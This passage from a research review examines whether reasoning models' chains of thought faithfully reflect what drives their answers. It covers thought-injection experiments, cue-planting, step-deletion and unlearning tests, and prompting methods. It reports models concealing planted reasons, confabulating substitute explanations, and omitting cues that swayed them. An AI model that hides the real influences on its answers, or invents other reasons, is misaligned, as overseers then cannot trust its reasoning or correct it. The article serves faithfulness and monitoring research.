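The comparison with professional training is limited, however, because developers can adjust a model until a given sentence becomes more probable, and no teacher can do that to a student's brain. Developers can also reward the wording of the trace itself, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1 to keep to one language. Ericsson and Simon trusted thinking aloud because of a theory of how speech draws on short-term memory. Training can change how a model's words relate to its computation, so their theory doesn't justify the same trust in a model's trace,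 even when the model is given the right think-aloud instruction. This is also a reason to expect that the method of elicitation could matter, since a prompt changes only the request, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the system that responds to it.

### Asking a model why it left out Einstein

The closest language-model counterpart to Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is Thought Injection, a method that Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three reasoning models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", each with one item that nearly always appeared in the answer. They then inserted a sentence into the trace, as though the model had written it, stating a decision to leave that item out. In an extreme version, the reason for avoiding Einstein was that he was human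 and the writer hated humans, and in a plausible version it was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Afterwards the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

| Model | Still named the item: extreme | Still named the item: plausible | Disclosed the planted reason: extreme | Disclosed the planted reason: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
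| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted sentence, all three models named the expected item more than 99% of the time. The text in the trace clearly affected the answer. But the planted sentence stated an explicit decision, so the result is weaker evidence that the models' own, more tentative reasoning has the same influence.

When the models did not disclose the planted reason, they typically made up another, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Hao and colleagues counted a response as disclosure only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so their count may leave out some partial admissions.

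It is also unclear which answers the follow-up question covered. The paper describes it as a question for answers that had dropped the item, but the 30,000 follow-ups equal the total number of answers with a planted sentence. If the follow-ups included answers that still named Einstein, the question made no sense in those cases, and R1's disclosure rate among the answers that did drop the item could be as high as 63% for plausible reasons. The rate for extreme reasons, which is the more striking result, would still be at most 7%.

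Unlike Maier's participants, the models don't seem to have lost the relevant information. In one of the rare disclosures, the model described an irrational instruction in its "private" thinking section, so it evidently had access to the planted text. Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people overlook implausible causes could still explain the pattern, because hatred of humans is an implausible reason for an assistant to leave out Einstein. Another explanation is that training has taught models to avoid saying such things to users. Both explanations predict that models will disclose plausible reasons more often, and all three models did.

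Hao and colleagues favour an interpretation closer to concealment. They found that Qwen3-8B's activations during its explanations partly aligned with directions associated with sycophancy and dishonesty. This is weak evidence because the model disclosed the planted reason so rarely that there were few honest explanations for comparison. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) found that models with an altered internal state sometimes invented a mistake by the user to explain the mismatch.

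These experiments test a model's later account of its answer, which corresponds to a retrospective report. The trace contained the real reason in plain words, so reading it would have revealed more than asking the model. The results can't show whether elicitation matters, because all three models had already been trained extensively in reasoning. Even within the Qwen3 family, the two models' disclosure rates for plausible reasons were 71% and 14%.

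## Four answers researchers give

Researchers give four main answers to the question of whether elicitation changes faithfulness. Some think reinforcement learning makes traces more faithful, and others think it can make them less faithful. A third group thinks the differences come mainly from the task, and a fourth doubts that the question has a single answer.

### The dependence view

The most optimistic answer comes from Abhinaba Basu and Pavan Chakraborty, who wrote *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. Their argument is roughly this:

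1. If you can delete any step of a trace without changing the answer, the trace is decoration.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems makes a model's answers depend on its written steps.
3. A prompt changes what the model writes, but hardly changes how much the answer depends on it.
4. So models trained to reason by reinforcement learning have more faithful traces than models that are only prompted to reason.

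They base the second premise on comparisons between models. A possible mechanism is that training rewards steps that lead to correct answers and so makes them more common. If they are right that "faithfulness is a model property, not a prompt property", deleting a step should change the answers of models trained this way more often than those of prompted models. Neither extra "thinking" text without this training nor a better prompt should make much difference.

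One objection is that a model may have several independent arguments for the same answer, so deleting a step from one would change nothing even if the model had used them all. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if *k* arguments are each enough for the answer, deleting one step breaks at most 1/*k* of them, so the answer should change at most 1/*k* of the time. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive, deleting a step changed its answer 0.1% of the time. They conclude that the model would need at least 1,000 separate arguments, which is absurd.

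This gets the inequality backwards. A rate of at most 1/*k* implies that *k* is at most 1,000, and two independent arguments are enough to make any single deletion harmless. A low rate is therefore weaker evidence of decoration than they suggest, though a high rate is still evidence that the steps matter.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, make a more cautious argument, about whether models mention a cue rather than whether it influences them. They observe that models often reason badly about things they have not written down. Suppose the question mentions that a professor favours option C. A model that writes this down can consider that professors usually know their subject, but that the case for C looks weak, so this one may have misread the question. If mentioning relevant considerations leads to more correct answers, rewarding correct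 answers will reinforce the habit, which might then extend to mentioning planted cues. Chua and Evans offer this only as a possibility.

They also suggest that some of the apparent benefit of outcome-based reinforcement learning (RLVR) may come from avoiding pressures found in other kinds of training. Developers often train ordinary chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores whole responses according to what people are likely to prefer. The reward model has no information about whether the professor's opinion changed the answer, so it may penalize an honest mention of it as a hallucination. Users may also prefer a tidy argument to visible hesitation. Length penalties could similarly teach models to skip steps.

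The argument works best for cues that take some thought to evaluate. A model can copy an answer key from the metadata without weighing anything, so there is less reason to expect it to mention the key. Chua and Evans also note that models distilled from R1 name cues fairly often, which suggests that a model can learn to do this by imitation.

### The free-trace view

Other researchers start from the same reward and reach nearly the opposite conclusion:

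1. RLVR gives the same reward to any two responses with the same final answer, however different their traces are.
2. A model can often learn to give better answers without learning to reason better in words.
3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written reasoning, by contrast, trains the model to produce a coherent argument together with the answer it supports.
4. So SFT should largely preserve the connection between trace and answer, while reinforcement learning can loosen it.

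Han, Lee and Do (2026) defend this view in *RFEval*. They use the term "reasoning shells" for the resulting incoherent traces, which accompany answers that still earn the reward. If they are right, a model's traces should become less faithful between SFT and the end of reinforcement learning, even as its accuracy stays steady or improves.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, accept the first two premises but give imitation a different role. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce text the model sometimes produces. If useful written reasoning for a task is too different from what the model normally writes, the model may never produce it during training, and accuracy will improve in some other way. Yu and colleagues suggest that a few worked examples can get the model to start producing such reasoning, and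 that reinforcement learning may then strengthen the connection between the reasoning and the answer.

A trace may still be faithful when the reward ignores it. The model then has no direct incentive to make the trace look good, which Korbak's group count as an advantage. The premise about SFT is also weaker than it first appears. SFT rewards text in which the answer follows from the argument, but a model could learn to write such text while getting its answers some other way.

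Developers may also be able to change how the training algorithm updates the model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes doing this while leaving the rewards as they are, so that more of the effect of a shortcut passes through the trace.

### The task view

Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) made the main argument that the task decides, which Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, set out and extend. It builds on the limit that Li's group quantified:

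1. Some answers take more sequential steps than a model can do in one pass.
2. The model can get past this limit only by writing down intermediate results.
3. So if it reaches such an answer by working it out, the steps must be in the trace, whatever elicitation produced the trace.

Emmons and colleagues contrast this with a post-hoc trace, which need not contain the real reason for the answer. The same distinction applies to cues. A model can copy an answer from the metadata without mentioning it, but if the metadata instead gives an arithmetic rule for finding the answer, the model may have to do the arithmetic in its trace. On this view, models should leave easy cues out of their traces more often than hard ones, and differences between elicitation methods should shrink as the necessary computation grows.

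This argument has the firmest theoretical basis of the four, but it has two limits. The steps have to be in the text, but not necessarily in a form that people can read, as He's group noted about their own theorems. The argument also doesn't cover motives. A model that decodes an arithmetic cue has to write out the arithmetic, but it doesn't have to write out why it relied on the result.

It also matters whether the model's way of answering a hard question is itself hard. A difficult chemistry problem becomes easy if the answer is in the metadata. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) suggest this may partly explain why traces revealed less about cues on harder questions, since a model that can't derive the answer may fall back on the cue without saying so.

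Whether a task requires a trace also depends on the model, even for the same type of puzzle. Dhoot and colleagues measure this need as accuracy with a trace minus accuracy without one. They also observed that models often wrote out the decoding of a cue when they could have done it silently, which necessity can't explain. They conjecture that post-training has entrenched this habit, which would mean that elicitation matters after all.

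### The separate-measures view

Some researchers think the disagreement is partly about what to measure. Their argument can be put like this:

1. Influence, disclosure and predictive value are different properties.
2. A trace can do well on one of these and badly on another.
3. So a change in elicitation could improve one and worsen another, and "is this trace more faithful?" has no answer until someone specifies the measure.

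In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe some traces that moved the model towards the cued answer without acknowledging the cue, and others that acknowledged the cue although the model already favoured that answer before the trace began. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a trace could also leave out the cue and still contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce the answer.

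Zaman and Srivastava attribute many such omissions to the trace being short. As evidence, they note that sampling more traces from the same model made it more likely that at least one would mention a professor's opinion. But this would happen even if the model mentioned the cue at random. A model that mentioned it in 10% of its traces would do so at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time, but a user who read only one trace would miss it nine times out of ten.

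The three measures could also usually agree, even if they are distinct in principle. In one of the two models that Xiong and colleagues trained, a test based on cues and a test based on editing the trace mostly agreed. In the other model, they agreed less consistently. If the measures usually agree, "more faithful" is a reasonable shorthand.

### Which of these can be true together

The dependence and free-trace views are more compatible than they look. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a question, and eight of them contain full working. If six of those eight are correct, but only two of the eight without working are, half of all the responses are correct. Under DeepSeek's formula, each correct response then scores +1 and each wrong one −1. The average score is

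$$\frac{6 - 2}{8} = +0.5$$

for responses with working and −0.5 for those without, so training favours the working. If four responses in each group are correct, both averages are zero and training is indifferent to whether the model writes out its working.

RLVR therefore reinforces written steps to the extent that they help the model get the answer right. The dependence view would then be right about some tasks and the free-trace view about others, roughly as the task view predicts. This doesn't settle the question of disclosure, because written steps can help a model answer correctly without mentioning everything that affected the answer.

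Basu and Chakraborty seem to accept part of this, since they cite Han and colleagues' result as a reason to reward models directly for steps that change the answer. That fits poorly with crediting reinforcement learning so heavily, unless the benefit depends on the task or on how one measures faithfulness.

A prediction based on the dependence view could also be correct for the wrong reason. Xiong and colleagues found that traces often became more informative about cues early in RLVR. They link this to less varied responses and more attention to the question, rather than to greater reliance on the trace.

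The strongest versions of these answers conflict. If only reinforcement learning can produce traces that models use, a prompted model shouldn't need its trace even on problems it can't solve in one pass, but the task view implies that it does.

### Where they part

| Point | Dependence | Free trace | Task | Separate measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Influence, or disclosure in the cautious version | Consistency and influence | Whether the necessary steps appear | Each measure separately |
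| Effect of a new prompt | Small | No clear prediction | Small where the task requires a trace | May differ by measure |
| Effect of SFT | Less than reinforcement learning, though it can pass on habits | Largely preserves the connection, or prepares reward to strengthen it | Small where the task requires a trace | May differ by measure |
| Effect of RLVR | Strengthens the connection | Can loosen it | Small where the task requires a trace | May differ by measure |

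Basu and Chakraborty could disagree with Han's group simply because they measure faithfulness differently. Basu and Chakraborty delete steps and check whether the answer changes. Han and colleagues insert a flawed argument into the trace. To count as faithful, the model has to keep a consistent position or openly justify changing it, and the inserted argument has to change either the reasoning's position or the answer. A model that spots the flaw, explains it and keeps its original answer fails this test, because the argument had no influence. Reinforcement learning could therefore lower a model's score by making it better at catching errors.

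Researchers also disagree about whether any method can change faithfulness much without changing the model's weights. The dependence view suggests that prompting can't. Steering is a harder case because it changes the activations that produce both the trace and the answer, so it could in principle change how much the answer depends on the trace without any training.

Researchers also disagree about what imitation and reward each contribute. According to Han and colleagues, imitation largely preserves the connection and reward can erode it, whereas Yu and colleagues hold that a little imitation allows reward to strengthen it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that distilled models rely heavily on their traces because they learned procedures from a stronger model and had no later training on human preferences. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would test the first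 two accounts directly, since they imply opposite changes.

Finally, if the task affects faithfulness more than training does, the difference in faithfulness between SFT and RLVR checkpoints should shrink on problems that neither can solve without a trace. If training matters more, a clear difference should remain even on those problems.

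## How faithfulness is tested, and why the tests disagree

Researchers test faithfulness by changing the trace, the question or the model's weights and seeing how this affects the answer. The same trace can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Cutting the trace short or adding a mistake

Most tests that edit the trace are based on the work of Lanham and colleagues. They sampled 100 traces per question and split each into sentences, four on average. They then gave the model the question with none of the trace, added the trace back one sentence at a time, and asked for an answer at each step. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, it probably didn't need the rest. Lanham's group plotted how often the early answer matched the final one and used the area above that curve as a score, so 0 means cutting the trace never changed the answer.

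The algebra problems scored 0.44 and the easiest science questions 0.02. The score did not closely follow how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic problems from a Chinese civil service exam, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the score of 0.26 was the second highest, so a trace can evidently change many answers without improving accuracy on average.

In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the tested model continued from there. One problem was to find 24% of 30%. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. This test ranked the eight sets of questions in almost the same order as truncation did.

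Lanham's group also replaced traces with strings of dots, and accuracy was no higher than when the model answered directly. Paraphrasing the traces barely lowered accuracy. So the benefit of a trace seems to come from its meaning, not from the extra computing time or information hidden in the wording.

These tests measure whether the trace influences the answer. A changed answer is fairly good evidence that it does, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have caught the mistake, as it could in the test by Han's group, or worked out the missing part of a shortened trace. Lanham's group accept that even a post-hoc trace could be faithful.

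### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty delete a single sentence, leave the others in place and ask for the answer again. They also show the model each sentence alone. For a trace of *n* steps, this gives two fractions:

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\text{steps whose removal changes the answer}}{n} \qquad \text{Suf} = \frac{\text{steps that alone recover the answer}}{n}$$

They combine necessity and sufficiency into one score:

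$$\text{Nec} \times (1 - \text{Suf})$$

In one example, removing either of two steps from a six-step trace changes the answer, and one step is enough on its own to produce the original answer. The score multiplies the share of steps whose removal changes the answer by the share that are not enough on their own, which gives 2/6 × 5/6 = 0.28. When models judged whether reviews were positive, o4-mini scored 0.87 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.00.

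The test needs no access to the weights and costs a dollar or two per model and task. But the sufficiency prompt includes the original review along with the single step, so high sufficiency may only mean that the question is easy. GPT-5.4 recovered its answer 98% of the time, which is unsurprising if the review says "very, very slow".

High necessity can also be misleading. Nemotron-Ultra, a model from Nvidia, had a necessity of 73% on medical questions but an accuracy of only 26%. If a model is close to guessing, almost any change to the prompt could change its answer. Errors in extracting the answers can also distort the measurement. Basu and Chakraborty first measured Claude Opus's necessity on a news classification task at 73%, but it dropped to 3.5% after they fixed an error in how their program extracted the answers.

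### Planting a cue

Cue tests add a cue to the question, such as a professor's opinion, and measure how often the cue is disclosed in the reasoning trace. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, a trace passes if it includes a statement that the cue influenced the answer. A trace that repeats the professor's opinion only to reject it does not pass.

The test covers only the influence that the researchers planted, and someone has to decide whether each trace disclosed it. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to do this and checked 100 of its verdicts by hand. The model's verdicts matched their own 80% of the time, but its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%. Those percentages imply that about 16 traces disclosed the cue, and that the model identified five of them and wrongly credited nine others. Its total of 14 was close to the correct count only because its errors nearly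 cancelled out, so its verdicts on individual traces deserve little trust.

### Erasing a step from the weights

Deleting a sentence from a trace does not remove the knowledge behind it. If the trace says that fossil fuels come from decaying plants, the model will still know this after the sentence has gone. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to erase the knowledge itself. For each sentence, they trained a separate copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less probable. They then asked the copy for an answer without a trace. The trace counts as faithful if at least one copy changes its answer:

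$$\text{faithful} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ y^{(i)} \neq y \ \text{ for some step } i$$

Here $y$ is the original answer and $y^{(i)}$ is the answer after erasing step *i*. To check that erasing a step had not damaged the model more generally, Tutek's group gave each copy 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, at least 94% of those answers stayed the same. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, between 22% and 71% of traces passed, and in 12 of the 16, more traces passed this test than the added-mistake test.

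The erasure test measures whether the model relies on the content of a step when it answers without a trace, which is a different kind of influence from the one Lanham's group measured. Researchers can only use it where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, which excludes the cases where the trace changed the answer. A trace could also pass too easily, because one changed answer is enough and the erased sentence may be the one that states the conclusion.

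If erasing a step doesn't change the answer, that proves little, since the erasure may not have worked or the model may have had another route to the answer. Tutek's group therefore call their figures a lower bound on faithfulness. They also found that the steps with the largest effect were rarely the ones people thought best supported the answer (the correlation was only 0.15).

### Predicting answers to related questions

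Tests of predictive value leave the trace and the model alone. In the two-phase procedure that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes, the observer makes each prediction first without the explanation and then with it. For a trace, the value is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{predictive value} = \text{accuracy with the trace} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Mayne and colleagues rescale this difference into what they call normalised simulatability gain.

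The related question can also be the original question without its cue, which turns the prediction test into a test of disclosure. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, point out that plain accuracy is misleading here. The cues they kept for testing changed gpt-oss-120b's answer only 16% of the time, so an observer who always predicted "no effect" would be right 84% of the time. They use a combined measure instead:

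$$\sqrt{\text{share of real effects detected} \times \text{share of non-effects recognised}}$$

The observer who always predicts "no effect" scores zero on this.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that an observer may predict correctly from general knowledge and ignore the explanation. For their more general related questions, Hase and Potts chose cases where the model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer, which forces the observer to rely on the trace.

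The result also depends on the observer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their behaviour and tested the explanations on five observers. The explanations helped the weaker observers but, being confident, specific and often wrong, hurt the stronger ones. The models gave these explanations after answering, but a confident trace could mislead in the same way.

### One question, two traces

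Suppose researchers ask a model which of Earth, Jupiter, Mars and Venus has the shortest day. It correctly chooses Jupiter. When they add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is Mars" to the question, it switches to Mars.

In one possible trace, the model writes, "The professor thinks it is Mars. A professor would probably know. I'll go with Mars." Deleting any one sentence leaves the answer unchanged, because the professor's opinion is still in the question. Any one sentence on its own is also enough to produce the answer Mars.

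Now suppose it writes: "The planet with the shortest day spins fastest. Small planets spin faster than large ones. Mars is the smallest of the four." Deleting either the second or third sentence changes the answer back to Jupiter, and no single sentence is enough to change the answer from Jupiter.

| Test | Trace that credits the professor | Trace about the size of planets |
|---|---|---|
| Does it disclose the cue? | Yes | No |
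| Nec × (1 − Suf) | 0 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 2/3 × (1 − 0) = 0.67 |
| Can an observer predict the answer without the cue? | Yes: not Mars | No: expects Mars, but the model says Jupiter |

The first trace is more candid than the second, yet it counts as decoration under the deletion test. The second trace seems to have affected the answer, but it leaves out what prompted it. How well it helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related question depends on the question. If the researchers kept the professor's opinion but added that large planets spin faster, an observer who had read this trace would expect the model to go back to answering Jupiter, and might well be right.

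### The same models under three tests

The same kind of disagreement occurs in real models. Zaman and Srivastava took the traces that omitted the cue and replaced them with dots. They also erased individual steps of those traces from the weights. The percentages below come from their counts for the professor cue on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

| Result | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
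|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the cue | 17% of 1,427 | 2% of 161 |
| Answer changed when dots replaced the trace | 45% of 1,181 | 39% of 158 |
| Answer changed after erasing a step | 34% of 711 | 65% of 83 |

Gemma's traces look more faithful on the first two tests, and Llama's look much more faithful on the third. The comparison is rough, because each model switched its answer on a different set of questions and the erasure test applies to only some of those questions. But the ranking of two elicitation methods could also reverse depending on which test a researcher chose.

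### Sampling more traces

Zaman and Srivastava read the effect of extra samples as a sign that many traces are merely incomplete. To measure it, they sampled 128 traces per question and kept the *n* traces that ended in the cued answer. If *c* of those disclosed the cue, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen traces does so is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

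averaged over questions. The fraction is the chance of drawing only traces that omit the cue. With four traces, one of which discloses it, two draws give 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

For the professor cue, Gemma's figure reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the cue was an answer in the question's metadata or black squares marking the right option, more samples made little difference for the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the difference between cues as evidence that their method isn't just picking out lucky samples, since random disclosure should rise similarly for every cue.

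Chance alone would produce much the same contrast, which weakens this argument. On ARC-Easy, Gemma's disclosure rate in single traces was 17% for the professor cue and 0.4% for the metadata cue. If each trace independently had those chances of disclosure, 16 attempts would yield at least one disclosure about 95% of the time for the professor cue and 7% for the metadata cue. The real chances vary between questions, so this is only a rough check.

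Faithful@k also can't show whether the traces were simply too short, as Zaman and Srivastava suggest, because it gives the model more attempts without allowing longer traces.

### Training a model to pass one test

If all these tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two question sets. They sampled 40 traces per question and scored them on one test. Then they trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace (SFT) or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one (DPO), and measured how its scores on the other tests changed.

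| Trained to do better on | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A test that edits the trace | Erasing steps from the weights | 40 of 48 |
| Erasing steps from the weights | Tests that leave the weights alone | 47 of 55 |
| A test that edits the trace | A different test that edits the trace | 96 of 144 |

If training had no effect on the other tests, about half the cases would improve by chance, so the last row shows only a modest connection. The gains were also small. On one set of science questions, training directly on the erasure test raised the average erasure score by 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the dots test raised it by 0.040, and that test took a fraction of a second per question, compared with about 20 minutes for erasure.

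Training a model to do better on one test can make it do worse on another. When Sun and colleagues trained models to change their answers after a mistake was added to the trace, the models did worse on the paraphrasing test in 8 of 12 cases. A model passes that test by keeping its answer when the trace is reworded without changing its meaning. Training the models to respond to mistakes seems to have made them respond to harmless rewording too.

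Sun and colleagues left out cue tests because the results depend so much on how one identifies an acknowledgement. Their experiment therefore can't show whether stronger influence leads to more disclosure. Hase and Potts trained for disclosure more directly, using traces that the model had rewritten to admit the cue's effect. This raised an observer's score on cued questions by 35 points, but the same method applied to ordinary related questions raised it by only 2. The improvement on cued questions also did not carry over to cues against an option, so the models may have learned a narrow habit.

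### Is leaving out the cue unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue mainly that a few sentences can't describe everything in a computation that involves billions of weights, but that what they do describe may still be true. They accept that cue tests are useful for checking whether models report a known influence, but think it is a mistake to call every omission unfaithful.

To support this, they measured two routes by which a cue could affect the answer. Let $p$ be the probability of the cued answer, $x$ the plain question, $x_h$ the question with the cue, and $c$ and $c_h$ the traces that the model wrote for each:

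$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The first adds the cue to the question but keeps the original trace, while the second keeps the plain question and swaps in the trace written under the cue's influence. For the professor cue, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces did not disclose the cue.

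This shows that the trace can pass on the cue's influence, but a post-hoc trace could do the same. If the model had settled on Mars because of the professor and then written a one-sided case for it, that case would still push the model towards Mars when pasted under the plain question. The result therefore doesn't establish that the trace led the model to its original answer.

The argument for calling the omission unfaithful is that the cue affected the answer, since these tests count only answers that changed when the researchers added it. Someone who reads the trace about small planets wrongly concludes that the model would have said Mars without the cue. Some of these traces also contain new errors that favour the cued answer. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear.

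Calling a trace "incomplete" seems fair when it contributed to the answer, as it apparently did in the 45% of Gemma's cases where replacing the trace with dots changed the answer. The description is much harder to defend for the metadata cue. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the answer in the metadata on 488 questions from OpenBookQA, another set of school science questions, and 471 of its traces left out the reason for the switch. Replacing those 471 traces with dots changed one answer.

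## Whether a different prompt can make a trace more faithful

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to try to make a trace more faithful. A prompt can change whether the model writes a trace, what form the trace takes, and whether the model is told to report what influenced it. Any of these changes can make a trace look more faithful when only its wording has changed.

Getting a model to write a trace helps only if the answer comes to depend on the text, or if the text helps an observer predict the model's other answers. With a new format, such as a list of subquestions, editing the steps should change the answer more often than before, and not simply because the model's answers have become less certain. An instruction to disclose influences should lead the model to name a cue when the cue changed the answer, and only then, without making the model follow cues more often.

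### Asking for justified steps

Basu and Chakraborty tested two alternative prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model, which had to label 100 film reviews as positive or negative. One prompt asked the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The traces grew from 12.3 steps to 17.6, but necessity (the share of steps whose removal changes the answer) rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model wrote about the importance of its steps without making its answers depend on them.

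The paper's combined score, Nec × (1 − Suf), roughly tripled, however, from 0.006 to 0.017, because the share of steps that were enough on their own fell from 96% to 89%. It was still far below o4-mini's 0.87.

The other prompt asked the model to go through the key indicators of sentiment one by one. Necessity rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The extra errors could account for the whole increase. If necessity stayed at 11.9% on the reviews the model still got right, a necessity of about 48% on the 24 it got wrong would bring the overall figure to 20.6%. That is plausible if the model was close to guessing on those 24.

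The 14.1% and the 11.9% both come from the standard prompt. In the main experiment, with 500 reviews, the figure was 10.8%. A difference of 1.3 points is therefore well within the variation between runs.

Basu and Chakraborty compared two prompts on one model and one easy task, which is too little to support their broad claim that faithfulness doesn't depend on the prompt. DeepSeek's accuracy on these reviews was about the same with and without a trace, and the deletion test shows it the review again, so it can answer without using the remaining steps. Under those conditions, a prompt has little chance of making the steps necessary. Maths problems would have been a better choice, because a trace raised DeepSeek's accuracy on them by 55 points. Basu and Chakraborty also concede in their limitations that other prompting strategies might elicit different behaviour. Their experiment does show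 that neither prompt made DeepSeek depend on its steps nearly as much as o4-mini did.

### Splitting the question into smaller ones

Older evidence suggests that the form of a trace can matter more than this. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of prompting an Anthropic chat model on 1,200 questions. One used an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Another had the model break the question into subquestions and answer them in turn, in one continuous text.

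The third, factored decomposition, also used subquestions, but the model answered each one in a fresh context that did not contain the original question. For example, if the original question was "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?", the model might be asked separately how many members each band had. It would then see both answers with the original question and give its final answer.

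| Measure | Ordinary trace | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the trace short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to an added mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the context contained a bias | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

The middle column best isolates the effect of form, because the model still wrote everything in one go. An added mistake affected the answer about three times as much as with an ordinary trace. Accuracy barely changed, so this was not just a result of lower confidence. The prompt alone gave the trace more influence over the answer, probably in part because later subquestions often reuse earlier answers and carry mistakes forward. But cutting the trace short had only a slightly larger effect than with an ordinary trace, and biased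 contexts did more damage.

Answering the subquestions separately reduced the effect of bias much more, largely because it hid the bias from the model. If a user suggests that the two bands were the same size, the model doesn't see that suggestion when it counts Guster's members. The last row of the table measures how far a bias moved the answers, so it doesn't show that the model's reasoning disclosed the bias more often. The procedure changed the computation, which may be more useful in practice than describing the old one better, though it also lowered accuracy by four points.

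### Showing the model faithful examples

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to make a model's traces more faithful by showing it examples. They scored the model's own traces for faithfulness with a version of Lanham's truncation test, then put some of those traces in the prompt before a new question. They compared eight ways of choosing the examples, from random selection to taking the highest-scoring traces, on three models and three sets of questions.

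The gains were small and uneven. On LogiQA, the best selection raised GPT-4's faithfulness score from 0.21 to 0.28. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the score rose from 0.04 to 0.11, but accuracy dropped from 90% to 82%. Llama 3 8B gained no more than 0.04 on any of the three sets. Ley and colleagues conclude that examples can improve faithfulness somewhat, usually while lowering accuracy.

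When prompts with examples chosen for faithfulness were compared with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, 12 of the 72 differences in faithfulness were statistically significant at the 5% level, and all 12 were increases. The researchers also compared them with a control prompt whose examples were plain questions and answers with no reasoning. Only five of those 72 differences were significant, and two of the five were decreases. Chance alone would produce three or four significant differences. Having examples in the prompt may help a little, but these results show no sign that choosing them for faithfulness helps.

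Hase and Potts describe prompting and question decomposition as the early phase of this research. More recent methods mostly train the model instead.

### Turning reasoning on, turning it up, or putting it first

Some models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. Basu and Chakraborty compared xAI's Grok-4-fast with this mode on and off.

| Grok-4-fast | Necessity, sentiment | Necessity, maths | Nec × (1 − Suf), maths |
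|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 1.4% | 15.7% | 0.027 |
| Reasoning off | 7.2% | 6.5% | 0.039 |

The paper emphasises that reasoning lowered necessity on the sentiment task, and calls the maths results comparable. But reasoning raised necessity on maths, and by more than it lowered it on sentiment. The combined score still favours the non-reasoning mode on maths, because 83% of steps were enough on their own with reasoning on, compared with 40% with it off. The effect of turning reasoning on therefore depends on the task and the measure.

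Basu and Chakraborty use Grok to argue that extra thinking doesn't help without reinforcement learning on reasoning. However, xAI has not said whether it trained Grok's reasoning mode that way. Basu and Chakraborty infer from the mode's behavior that it lacked this training, which makes their argument circular.

The deletion test may also underestimate necessity in a reasoning mode, because a model that can think again before it answers each test question can work out whatever the researchers deleted. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since o4-mini also thinks before answering and its necessity was 88% on both tasks.

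Other models let the user choose how much the model reasons. When Hase and Potts set gpt-oss-120b to low, medium and high effort, an observer's ability to tell from the trace whether a cue had changed the answer stayed about the same. The amount of reasoning a model does can differ from the budget it is given, so *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measures the actual amount.

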